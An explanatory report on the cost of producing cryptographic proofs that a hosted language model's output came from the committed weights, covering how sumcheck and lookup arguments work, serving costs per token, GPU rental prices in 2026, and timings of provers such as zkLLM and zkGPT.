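# What it costs to prove a language model's output, compared with serving it

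## What does a proof of a model's output show, and what must the prover pay for?

Most people who use a large language model reach it through a hosted service and cannot see what runs on the provider's computers. A provider that advertises a large model could save money by answering with a smaller one when demand is high, or by storing the model's numbers at a lower precision than it claims. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways to save, such as skipping part of the model, dropping the early turns of a long conversation or sending back a stored answer to a similar question. If a provider takes these shortcuts only now and then, customers cannot detect them from the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that routing services could quietly pass requests to a cheaper model, and that attackers could tamper with the reply.

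Running a trained model is called inference, and verifiable inference aims to give the customer a way to check it. Methods include trusted hardware, re-execution by someone else who holds the model, and statistical fingerprints of the computation. The most demanding method is a cryptographic proof, a file that accompanies the reply and that anyone can check on an ordinary computer without trusting a chip maker or holding the model. The party that makes the proof, here the provider, is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier.

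### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training, and a large model has billions of them. Nearly all current models are transformers, which represent each token as a row of numbers and pass the rows through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both consist mainly of matrix products with the weights, with a few non-linear functions in between. Qwen2.5-32B, the open model Solberg (2026) uses as a running example in *Sable*, has 64 layers and rows of 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next one by taking the highest score (greedy choice) or making a weighted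 random draw (sampling).

The work has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single larger one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in every layer and uses eight for each token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of the total. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, with roughly 17 billion active per token, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

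### What the proof establishes

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them so that it cannot change them later. Each reply then comes with a proof of one statement: the weights behind this commitment, run on this prompt, gave this reply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes this arrangement for FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry collaborators and released in November 2026. (Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate project by an independent researcher.)

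Solberg defines the statement that Sable, a prover for open models, proves. The statement contains the commitment, the prompt, the reply, a decoding policy and a random number that the client supplies. The policy sets the sampling temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. The client's number goes into the seed for sampling, so the provider cannot choose the randomness. The reply must also end where the policy allows. Otherwise every truncated version of a correct reply would also pass, and a provider could save money by cutting replies short.

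The prover can cover a 200-token reply in a single pass through the model, without a separate proof for each decoding step. The whole reply exists before the prover starts, so the prover can run the prompt and reply through the model together, as in prefill, and show that each reply token is the one the model selects at the position before it. For a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens, the pass covers P + G − 1 positions, because the last reply token is never an input to the model. A 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply take 1,199 positions.

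Some systems prove less than this. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the greedy choice of next token after a 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than greedy choice. The system does not check random sampling.

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the output, but not that the output is true. If the model gets a date wrong, the proof is still valid. The proof also doesn't show that the commitment is to the model the provider advertises. A provider could commit to a weak model under a strong model's name and produce valid proofs for every reply. For this reason, Solberg has the verifier take the commitment from a public registry and never from the server. If the weights are open, anyone can check the commitment by recomputing it from them. If they are closed, outsiders learn only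 that the same committed weights were used for every reply. Constantin notes that independent evaluators could use this to confirm that the model they test is the one the provider serves.

### One matrix product, step by step

As a small example, suppose two tokens enter a layer as the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix with rows (0.52, 0.27) and (0.02, 0.74).

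The first step is to convert the model to integers. Models normally run in floating point, where rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different results on different software or in a different batch of requests, and one changed token can change every token after it. A proof needs an exact relation, so most provers work with an integer model, which is a version of the model that uses exact integer arithmetic. In this example, it is enough to multiply the weights by four and round, which gives the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The product then has the rows (2, 7) and (6, 15), in units of a quarter. The last entry represents 3.75, while the original weights would have given 3.77.

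Such differences add up over a whole model. On a standard text collection, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same greedy token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that served the original and proved the integer version would be proving a different computation from the one that produced the customer's output. This is Song's main objection to earlier full proofs. When the two versions pick different tokens, even an honest provider cannot produce a valid proof of the token it served. Sable avoids the problem by requiring the provider to serve the integer model. Song keeps the floating-point model and checks sampled parts of its computation within a rounding tolerance, but this gives a weaker guarantee, which only limits how much of the computation can be wrong.

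Next, the prover commits to the weights 2, 1, 0 and 3, which it does only once, and to the values the model produces, which it does for every request. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two common constructions. The first encodes the data with an error-correcting code and hashes the result, pair by pair, into a tree with a short value at the top. In Sable, the code doubles the length of the data, and changing a single entry alters more than half of the encoded version, so a few random spot checks will expose a change. The second construction turns the data into a weighted sum of points on an elliptic curve.

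Now the prover has to show that the product is correct. The verifier could easily recompute four entries, but real matrices have millions, so it uses random numbers to reduce the claim to a single number. It draws one random number for the rows and one for the columns. A draw of r multiplies the first row by 1 − r and the second by r, and the columns work the same way. If the verifier draws 2 for the rows and 3 for the columns, the row factors are −1 and 2, and the column factors are −2 and 3. Multiplying the product's rows by their factors and adding them gives (10, 23). Applying the column factors then gives −2 × 10 + 3 × 23 = 49. A product with any wrong entry would almost certainly give a different number, provided the verifier draws from a large enough range.

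The same factors reduce the input to the pair (5, 6) and the weights to the pair (−1, 9), and indeed 5 × (−1) + 6 × 9 = 49. In a real model this sum has thousands of terms. Sumcheck is the protocol that reduces a claim about such a sum to a few short rounds, and the toy case needs just one:

1. The prover draws a straight line through each pair, 5 + k and −1 + 10k, so that k = 0 and k = 1 give back the two entries. It multiplies the lines and sends the result, −5 + 49k + 10k².
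2. The verifier adds the values at k = 0 and k = 1. They are −5 and 54, and the sum is 49, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, where the polynomial equals 351. What remains is to confirm that the input's line has the value 9 there and the weights' line the value 39, since 9 × 39 = 351.

Suppose the provider had used a different matrix, with a 2 in place of the 3. Its product condenses to 31, and the polynomial −5 + 34k + 7k² passes the second step. At k = 4 the polynomial equals 243, so the weights' line would have to equal 27 there. The published commitment gives 39, so the verifier rejects the proof. Two different quadratics agree in at most two points, so the cheat survives a round only if the verifier draws one of those points, out of about 2^124 possibilities in Sable.

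### The non-linear function and the opening

The layer then applies a non-linear function to the four results. Qwen models use SiLU, which maps x to x/(1 + e^−x). Exponentials are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so the designers of the proof system fix a table of all permitted input-output pairs in advance. In units of a quarter, the table maps 2 to 1, 7 to 6, 6 to 5 and 15 to 15. The prover then shows that the table contains each pair the layer used, with a protocol called a lookup argument.

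The version Solberg uses turns each pair into a single number, *a*, with a random combination, then compares two sums at a random point Z. The first sum adds 1/(Z − *a*) for every pair in the computation. The second adds the same fraction for every entry in the table, multiplied by the number of times the prover claims to have used that entry. If the prover includes a false pair, such as 7 to 7, the first sum contains a fraction that no term in the second can match.

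The last step is to open the commitment. The verifier still needs proof that the weights' line has the value 39 at k = 4, and this number depends on all four weights: (1 − 4) × (−1) + 4 × 9 = 39. The prover therefore has to show that a weighted sum over the entire committed list has the stated value, not just reveal one stored entry. In Sable, the prover folds the list in half with a random challenge and repeats this until one number is left. The verifier checks a sample of positions along the way against the hash tree.

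The input was the previous layer's output, so the claim that its line has the value 9 becomes a claim about that layer's output. The proof works backward this way through the whole model until it reaches the tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the prover must also show that the router picked the experts with the highest scores. The prover and verifier can both derive the "random" challenges by hashing everything the prover has written so far, so the prover can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

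### Why checking is cheap

Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, multiplications. Each condensed sum has 8,192 terms, which is 2^13, so sumcheck needs 13 rounds. In each round, the verifier evaluates one small polynomial. These small checks are enough because the prover does not know the next challenge in advance. The prover needs all the numbers to be ready for any challenge, even though the verifier looks at only one of them.

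Checking a proof for a whole model takes seconds. Pogorelec reports that checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 on one. Sable's verifier takes 19 to 56 seconds on one core. Neither needs a GPU, the type of processor used to run these models and generate the proofs.

### Whether the proof hides the weights

A sound proof can still leak the model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals the stretched weights at 153 random places per block, and these values accumulate because every proof reopens the same commitment. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight. A company that served a closed model this way would eventually disclose its weights, so Sable as built suits models whose weights are already public.

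A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so a provider can prove its replies while keeping its parameters private, as Qu, Sun and colleagues intended in *zkGPT*. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but its hiding commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches. Solberg gives a maximum of 688,127. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which is consistent with the roughly 16 million that Pogorelec reports. After that, the provider presumably has to commit again, which takes about 39 minutes.

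Song describes a subtler leak. A provider may sometimes fail to produce a proof because floating-point and integer results diverge. These failures depend on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sends enough requests can learn about them from the pattern of failures.

### What the prover pays for

Sumcheck on the matrix products accounts for a modest share of the prover's operations. For the two large matrices above, the prover's work in sumcheck grows with their 134 million entries (2 × 8,192²) rather than with the 550 billion multiplications needed to multiply them. Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving still takes far more computing resources than running the model.

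One source of overhead is the arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they have specialized units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proofs use a finite field, in practice whole numbers modulo a large prime. Each number takes up 31 to 64 bits in recent systems and about 256 in those based on elliptic curves, where a single multiplication breaks down into many smaller ones. GPU provers run almost entirely on the chip's ordinary integer circuits, and until very recently they left the specialized units idle.

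Arithmetic modulo a small prime is faster, but values can more easily exceed the prime and wrap around. Modulo 11, the entry 15 in the example would be indistinguishable from 4, so a prover could swap one for the other. Sable's prime is close to 2^31, and sums inside a transformer can reach 2^30, so Solberg has to prove for every operation that no value wraps around.

The prover must also account for the witness, the set of all intermediate values of the computation. A server can discard an intermediate value as soon as the next step has used it, but the prover must account for every one, as well as every table lookup. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 committed numbers. That is nearly 19 times the model's 32 billion weights, and at four bytes each the numbers would fill 2.4 terabytes. Many of them come from attention. Each token attends to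 itself and to all earlier ones, which makes about 134 million pairs per attention head. With 40 heads in each of 64 layers, there are about 3.4 × 10^11 pairs, and each requires its own exponential lookup.

The third cost is committing to all of this data, which requires the prover to encode and hash every number or multiply it into a sum of curve points. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to and proving a single list of 2^28 numbers, about 1.1 gigabytes, took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. The provider needs a new commitment to the witness for each request, but it can commit to the weights once and reuse the result because they stay the same between requests. It must still open that commitment for each proof or batch of proofs.

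The last source of overhead is moving data. A witness of terabytes does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a typical data-center GPU, so the prover generates it in pieces, commits to each, and needs the pieces again later to answer the verifier's challenges. It can fetch them from slower memory or recompute them. Sable recomputes much of its witness and goes through the model twice, layer by layer. FlashProve streams the weights through the GPU in layer-sized segments and, by Pogorelec's figures, needs about 290 gigabytes of memory on the host machine. Which of the four sources of overhead is largest depends on the prover and the length of the text.

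Provers differ in hardware, model and length of text, so comparing them requires a common unit. Both proving and serving can be measured in GPU-hours per million tokens. For example, a GPU that processes 1,000 tokens a second takes 1,000 seconds, or 0.28 GPU-hours, to process a million. The overhead ratio is the GPU-hours needed to prove a set of tokens divided by the GPU-hours needed to serve them. This ratio is hard to interpret without its serving baseline, because a server handling many requests at once uses fewer GPU-hours per token than one handling few, which makes the ratio higher for the same proof.

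## What does it cost to serve a token without a proof?

The cost of serving a token is the price of a GPU-hour divided by the number of tokens the GPU processes in that hour. A GPU that rents for $3 an hour and generates 500 tokens a second produces 1.8 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.67 and take 0.56 GPU-hours. Doubling throughput halves the cost, according to GMI Cloud's *llama 70b h100 throughput*. Throughput also varies far more than rent. The same GPU running the same model can generate over twenty times as many tokens when it handles many requests at once.

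### Why a prompt token costs less than a generated one

Before a GPU can multiply by a weight matrix, it has to move the weights from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. For Qwen2.5-32B at 8 bits per weight, one pass through the model moves about 32 gigabytes. The server moves the weights once for the whole prompt during prefill, then again for every new token during decoding, when the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

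Solberg measured the difference between reading and generating a token on an RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. The model was Qwen2.5-32B in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, served with the open-source program SGLang. With a single request, SGLang read a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds and then generated 25.3 tokens a second. Each prompt token therefore took 0.11 milliseconds and each generated token about 40 milliseconds, roughly 350 times as long.

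Providers narrow this gap by batching, or decoding many requests together, so that each pass over the weights yields one token for every request. With 32 requests, a decoding step took 59 milliseconds instead of 40 but produced 32 tokens instead of one, and throughput rose to 542 tokens a second. Batching barely sped up prefill (from about 8,900 to about 8,980 tokens a second), presumably because a single long prompt already keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

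Batching slows replies for each user. The whole batch took 14.6 seconds to get its first tokens, and each user then received about 17 tokens a second instead of 25. A provider that promises fast replies has to run smaller batches, which cost more per token.

### A worked example

Solberg timed a job of 32 requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. We calculated the GPU-hours and dollar figures below from Solberg's timings, using a GPU price of $2.50 an hour, the public on-demand price at the cloud company CoreWeave in October 2026.

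- **Prefill.** The 32 prompts contain 131,072 tokens and take 14.6 seconds. At that speed a million prompt tokens take 111 seconds, or 0.031 GPU-hours, and cost about $0.08.
- **Decoding.** At 542 tokens a second, a million generated tokens take 1,845 seconds, or 0.51 GPU-hours, and cost about $1.28. Even with batching, a generated token costs some 17 times as much as a prompt token.
- **The whole job.** The GPU generates 16,384 tokens in 44.8 seconds, or 365.7 a second with the prefill time included. A million generated tokens then take 0.76 GPU-hours and cost about $1.90.

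The last figure includes the cost of processing the prompts but divides it among the reply tokens alone. Dividing the same 44.8 seconds by all 147,456 prompt and reply tokens gives 0.084 GPU-hours, or about $0.21, per million tokens. Both figures come from the same total cost of 3.1 cents, or about a tenth of a cent per request. The second is better to compare with a proving cost per token, because a proof covers both the prompt and the reply, and its cost hardly depends on how the tokens are split between them.

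The average cost per token depends on the workload, because prefill is cheaper per token than decoding. Summarizing a long document is mostly prefill, while writing a long answer to a short question is mostly decoding.

The next table gives figures for the same job on other versions of the model. The last two columns are calculated by assigning all of the time to the generated tokens, as in the $1.90 figure.

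| Version served | Requests at once | Prompt tokens per second | Generated tokens per second (decoding only) | GPU-hours per million generated tokens | Dollars per million generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1 | 8,900 | 25.3 | 11.2 | 28.02 |
| FP8 | 32 | 8,980 | 542 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 32 | 5,650 | 270 | 1.42 | 3.55 |
| Sable's integer model | 32 | 3,380 | 429 | 1.30 | 3.26 |

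### Number format, context length and idle time

The 16-bit version costs nearly twice as much as FP8, and memory is a large part of the reason. Its weights fill about 65 of the card's 96 gigabytes. The rest must hold the keys and values, which attention stores for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. The 32 requests needed room for 147,456 tokens, but only 89,581 fit. SGLang therefore ran about 19 requests at a time, so each pass over the weights produced fewer tokens.

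Longer contexts use up the same memory and add arithmetic in attention. On the serving engine Solberg wrote for the integer model, four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 5.6 seconds, while one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 9.6 seconds.

Sable can prove only replies produced by the integer model, shown in the last row of the table. In this test, serving that model cost 1.7 times as much as serving FP8. A provider that uses Sable pays the difference on every request, including those it never proves. Better software may close part of the gap, since the engine reads only two prompts at a time and runs its matrix products on code designed for an older generation of GPUs. But Solberg considers some extra cost unavoidable for any scheme that has to reproduce a computation exactly.

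Mixtures of experts need less arithmetic per token than dense models, but they benefit less from small batches. If 32 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B each chose eight of a layer's 128 experts at random, they would use about 87% of the experts. The server would still have to move most of the weights, and each active expert would work on only two or three tokens. Speed also depends on software written for mixtures of experts. In batches of 32, Solberg's engine generated 131 tokens a second with this model and 412 with the dense Qwen3-32B, although the dense model uses about ten times as many weights per token.

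None of these throughput figures accounts for idle time. A provider pays for its GPUs even when there are too few requests to keep them busy. If the GPU in the example were busy only half the time, the cost per million generated tokens would double from $1.90 to $3.80.

### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

The price of a GPU-hour varies, even for one type of GPU. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a 2026 on-demand price range of $2 to $12 an hour for the H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. The highest rates were for eight-GPU servers at the largest cloud companies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October figures of $2.74 for completed rentals at smaller, specialized cloud companies and $3.53 for the median advertised rate. The two series cover different samples and dates, so the gap between them does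 not measure the usual discount off advertised rates.

The price also depends on the contract term. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when on-demand capacity had sold out. Despite that rise, H100 prices have fallen a lot since 2023. The composite price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* went from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

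For other GPUs, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists rental indices beside its token prices. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects daily offers from two rental marketplaces, including offers for the workstation edition of the card in the worked example.

| GPU | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.64 | Silicon Data, November 2026 |
| H100 | 3.10 | Silicon Data, November 2026 |
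| B200 | 6.94 | Silicon Data, November 2026 |
| B300 | 7.59 | Silicon Data, November 2026 |
| MI300X (AMD) | 2.78 | Silicon Data, November 2026 |
| RTX PRO 6000, server edition | 2.50 | CoreWeave's price in Solberg, October 2026 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation edition | 1.46 | overfeed.news, typical marketplace offer, November 2026 |

The $1.90 in the worked example would fall to $1.11 at the marketplace price, assuming the workstation card is equally fast. A business that needs reliable capacity may not want to rent from a marketplace, so $1.90 is the safer baseline.

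The direction of GPU rents is also unclear. They rose over 2026 as a whole, but in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Dollar figures for serving and proving will go out of date as rents change, but the GPU-hours behind them change only with the hardware or software.

### A large model: Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick, the mixture-of-experts model that FlashProve proves, is a better guide to a large commercial service's costs than a 32-billion-parameter model on one card. According to insideHPC's *AI Inference* (2025), NVIDIA reported in May 2025 that a server with eight B200 GPUs running the model reached 72,000 tokens a second in its highest-throughput configuration. That is 9,000 tokens a second per GPU, or 0.031 GPU-hours per million tokens. At the November 2026 rent of $6.94 per GPU-hour, a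 million tokens would cost about $0.21.

If these are generated tokens, as the term usually implies, each costs about a sixth as much as a decoded token in the Qwen example. Maverick has twelve times as many parameters as the Qwen model, but only about half as many active ones. The B200 is also a much faster GPU, and a server with eight of them has room for far larger batches.

The same server can instead generate over 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, a speed independently measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. NVIDIA achieved this partly with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in parallel. If the server handled only one user, a million tokens would take 2.2 GPU-hours and cost about $15, roughly 70 times as much as in the high-throughput configuration. The actual cost in the fast configuration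 depends on how many users share the server.

The $0.21 is probably too low for an ordinary service. The company that sells the GPU produced the 72,000 figure under conditions it chose, and real traffic rarely keeps a server at its maximum. But serving software may have improved in the year and a half since then, which would lower the cost.

NVIDIA also advertised over 30,000 tokens a second for Maverick "on NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs", but the sentence giving that figure doesn't make clear how many GPUs it meant. If it meant one GPU, the figure is more than three times the 9,000 above. A reader on NVIDIA's developer forum asked for the prompt length, reply length, batch size and number of GPUs, which are all needed to turn the speed into a cost.

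A newer GPU lowers the cost per token only if its rental price rises proportionally less than its speed. For Llama 4 models, NVIDIA reports that the B200 has 3.4 times the throughput of the older H200 and a cost per token 2.6 times lower. These figures imply that renting a B200 costs about 1.3 times as much per hour as renting an H200. In November 2026, a B200 cost 2.2 times as much per hour as an H100, a GPU similar to the H200, so the saving may now be smaller than NVIDIA's figure.

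### The price a customer pays

Model providers usually charge API customers per million tokens, with different rates for prompt tokens and generated tokens. Many charge less for a cache hit, a prompt whose opening the server has recently processed and can reuse. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 4 Maverick* lists separate prices for all three.

Silicon Data put the average market price at $0.65 per million tokens on November 21, 2026, down from $0.79 a week earlier. The average covers more than 200 open and 120 proprietary models and gives more weight to those used more, so it can fall without any provider cutting its prices if customers move to cheaper models. It also hides large price differences between small open models and leading proprietary ones.

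In 2026, token prices fell while the cost of renting GPUs rose, Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, the average price dropped 39% and paid use grew 79%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

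A list price is a poor guide to what a provider spends on a token, because it may also cover staff, idle GPUs, the cost of training the model and a profit, or it may be set below cost to gain customers. Phillips argues that the industry as a whole charges less than it spends. This could be true even if the GPU time for each request is cheap, because the industry also spends money on building data centers.

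Rent is also an imperfect measure of cost. A company that owns its GPUs doesn't pay another company's profit margin, but it bears the risk that they sit idle or lose value. Better data may come from S&P Global's pricing service Platts, which began publishing daily price assessments per GPU-hour and per million output tokens on December 1, 2026, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*.

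The choice of baseline can change how expensive proving looks severalfold. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, a proof would cost nearly five times the $0.21 of GPU time in the Qwen example, but only about one and a half times the average market price of $0.65. The first comparison is relevant to a provider planning how many GPUs to buy, and the second to a customer deciding whether to pay extra for a proof.

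If the prover and the server use the same type of GPU, GPU-hours are enough to compare their costs, because the rent cancels out. A provider that serves on one type and proves on another has to convert the hours using the rent for each. At the November rents, an hour on a B200 costs as much as 2.2 hours on an H100 or 4.2 hours on an A100.

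## What did the first proofs for large language models cost?

ZKML, a prover published in 2024, took 4,026 seconds, or more than an hour, to prove a single run of GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its smallest version has only 124 million parameters. Qu and colleagues measured the time in 2025 for comparison, using 32 threads on a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor. The proof was small, at 7.8 kilobytes, and took 12 seconds to check.

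ZKML builds on Plonk, a general-purpose proof system that encodes a whole computation as polynomials. Qu and colleagues attribute most of its slowness to the Fourier transforms this encoding requires. Later provers were designed for neural networks, and most used sumcheck, which works on the matrices directly.

### zkLLM: 13 billion parameters on one GPU

In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang were the first to prove the outputs of models with up to 13 billion parameters. An older prover they tested on the same hardware ran out of memory on models larger than the biggest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They reported that zkLLM was about 50 times faster, but they had to estimate the older prover's time for the larger models.

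Sumcheck could already prove matrix products with little computation, so most of the new work in zkLLM went into the non-linear functions. Its lookup argument, tlookup, uses the test described earlier for Sable, which compares two sums of fractions at a random point. Earlier lookup arguments did much of their work in sequence, which is inefficient on a GPU, but tlookup lets the GPU compute every fraction independently. One sumcheck then confirms that each fraction times its denominator equals 1 and that the two sums agree.

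Table size was another obstacle. zkLLM stores each number as an integer scaled up by 2^16, so a product of two numbers has to be scaled down again. If the scaled-down result and the remainder can each take 65,536 values, a single table of all possible inputs needs about 4.3 billion entries. zkLLM instead looks them up separately, in two tables of 65,536 entries each.

Attention needed its own protocol, zkAttn. For each token, attention computes a row of scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. It does this with softmax, which takes the exponential of every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Each weight therefore depends on the whole row, and no table could list every possible row. zkAttn gets around this in three steps, shown here for a row with the scores 1 and 0:

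1. The prover subtracts a constant from both scores, chosen so that the exponentials will add up to 1. Here the constant is 1.313, and the scores become −0.313 and −1.313. The prover does not have to show how it found the constant.
2. It splits each score into digits and looks up the exponential of each digit in a small table. For −1.313 the digits stand for 1, 0.3, 0.01 and 0.003, and the product 0.368 × 0.741 × 0.990 × 0.997 gives 0.269. Four tables of ten entries do the work of one table of ten thousand.
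3. It proves that the row adds up to 1, as 0.731 + 0.269 does. A wrong constant would fail this test. With 1.413, for example, the row would add up to only 0.905.

In the experiments, zkAttn used five tables of 65,536 entries. The three lowest digits barely affect the result, so the prover treats their exponentials as 1 and shows only that the digits are in range. Rounding may also make the row sums differ slightly from 1. These approximations slightly raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.520 to 6.528 for Meta's LLaMa-2-13B on a standard text collection.

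Sun and colleagues published their timings in April 2024. They used inputs of 2,048 tokens and ran on 12 processor cores and one NVIDIA A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. OPT is an older family of open models from Meta. The per-token column is the proving time divided by 2,048.

| Model | One-time commitment (seconds) | Proving time (seconds) | Seconds per token | Proof size (kB) | Verification (seconds) |
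|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 | 73.9 | 0.036 | 141 | 0.34 |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 | 221 | 0.11 | 147 | 0.90 |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 | 713 | 0.35 | 160 | 3.71 |
| LLaMa-2-7B | 531 | 620 | 0.30 | 183 | 2.36 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 986 | 803 | 0.39 | 188 | 3.95 |

Proving LLaMa-2-13B's output at 0.39 seconds per token takes 109 GPU-hours per million tokens. An A100 rented for $1.64 an hour in November 2026, so the proofs would cost about $179 per million tokens, and the single proof would cost about 37 cents.

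The one-time commitment takes longer than the proof, but spread over a thousand proofs, its 986 seconds would add about one second to each. Commitment time grows in step with model size, while proving time grows far more slowly. OPT-13B has 104 times as many parameters as OPT-125M and took 108 times as long to commit to, but less than ten times as long to prove. Sun and colleagues attribute the slower growth in proving time to intermediate values growing less than the weights do and to larger matrices using the GPU more fully.

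These figures all cover one forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the model, not a whole generated reply. A pass over 2,048 tokens yields the scores for one new token, so the 0.39 seconds is the proving time per input token. A provider using zkLLM to prove a 200-token reply one token at a time, with a pass of this size for each, would need 200 × 803 seconds, or almost 45 hours.

### Why later measurements of zkLLM disagree

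Two groups ran zkLLM's public code in 2026, and one got a shorter time than the original while the other got a longer one. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) reported 388 seconds for LLaMa-2-7B on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, compared with the 620 seconds Sun and colleagues had needed on an A100. The paper used zkLLM as a baseline for a much lighter method based on spot checks.

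Anchuri and colleagues do not state their prompt length, so a shorter input may explain much of this gap. Xia and colleagues found that zkLLM took 1.42 times as long with 2,048 tokens as with 1,024. If the same ratio applied to the original measurement, 620 seconds would fall to about 440 with 1,024 tokens. The 388 seconds cannot be converted into a time per token without the prompt length.

Xia and colleagues got a much higher figure in November 2026. They timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model at 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, but never ran all 32 layers, which would take about 25.5 minutes at that rate. That is about 2.5 times the original 620 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. They describe it as roughly 1.9 times the original, but they compare it with 803 seconds, which is the time for the 13-billion-parameter model.

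Xia and colleagues note that they used the PCIe version of the A100 instead of the original test's SXM4 version, that they shared the server with other users, and that the public code is a reworked version of the original. At 1,024 tokens, the same layer took 33.6 seconds on the shared server and 29.1 seconds on a server they had to themselves, so sharing accounts for only a small part of the gap.

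Attempts to speed up the code reduced the total only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds per layer, and keeping intermediate values off the disk saved 1.3, but two other changes that should have helped made it slower. One of these was a standard method for adding up many curve points, whose fixed overhead outweighed the time it saved on small sums.

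Xia and colleagues found a flaw in the public code that matters more than any of these delays. The code does not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proves, so they could change the weights and the proof would still pass. A provider could therefore swap the model without being caught, which the proof is supposed to prevent. The flaw is in the reworked code, not in the protocol that Sun and colleagues describe, but it means that timings of this code do not measure a complete proof.

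### zkGPT: GPT-2 on an ordinary processor

In 2025, Qu and colleagues cut the time to produce a GPT-2 proof from ZKML's 4,026 seconds to 21.8 seconds, on the same 16-core server and without a GPU. The proof is 101 kilobytes and takes 0.35 seconds to check.

Much of the saving comes from checking results instead of recomputing them. In a division, for example, the prover supplies the answer and the proof confirms it. To confirm that 7 divided by 2 is 3 after rounding down, the proof only has to show that 7 − 2 × 3 is at least 0 and less than 2.

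Every rounding step requires a range check of this kind, so zkGPT merges neighboring steps and rounds once instead of twice. This removes nearly half of the rounding steps in some layers. zkGPT also commits to the intermediate results in advance, which lets it prove many layers in parallel. With both changes, the proof takes 21.8 seconds, and lookups still account for 12.1 of those. The proof would take 33.2 seconds without the merging and 36.5 seconds without the parallel layout.

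Qu and colleagues also ran zkLLM on GPT-2 and measured 15.8 seconds on an A100. They argue that zkGPT uses its hardware far more efficiently, because the A100 has about 30 times the computing power of their processor. That comparison is too generous to zkGPT, because the A100's rating of 312 trillion operations a second applies to its specialized matrix units, which zkLLM does not use.

The input was also very short. Xia and colleagues infer from the size of the matrices that it had 32 tokens, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. zkLLM needed 0.036 seconds per token for OPT-125M, a model of about the same size, though on a GPU and with an input 64 times as long.

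### Larger models on paper

In *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the company Polyhedra reported a proof for a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, that took about 2.7 hours on a single processor core. The post presents a prover called Expander and a compiler, zkPyTorch, that translates models written in the programming framework PyTorch into a form Expander can prove. The post is undated but describes four years of work since a 2020 paper.

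The post also describes this as 166 minutes for a "65 token inference", or 153 seconds per token. The system was built to verify a single output token, so most of the 65 were presumably prompt tokens. The post also says a high-performance processor can produce a proof "in just minutes". Dividing the work perfectly among 64 cores would cut the time from 166 minutes to 2.6, but the post reports a time for only one core.

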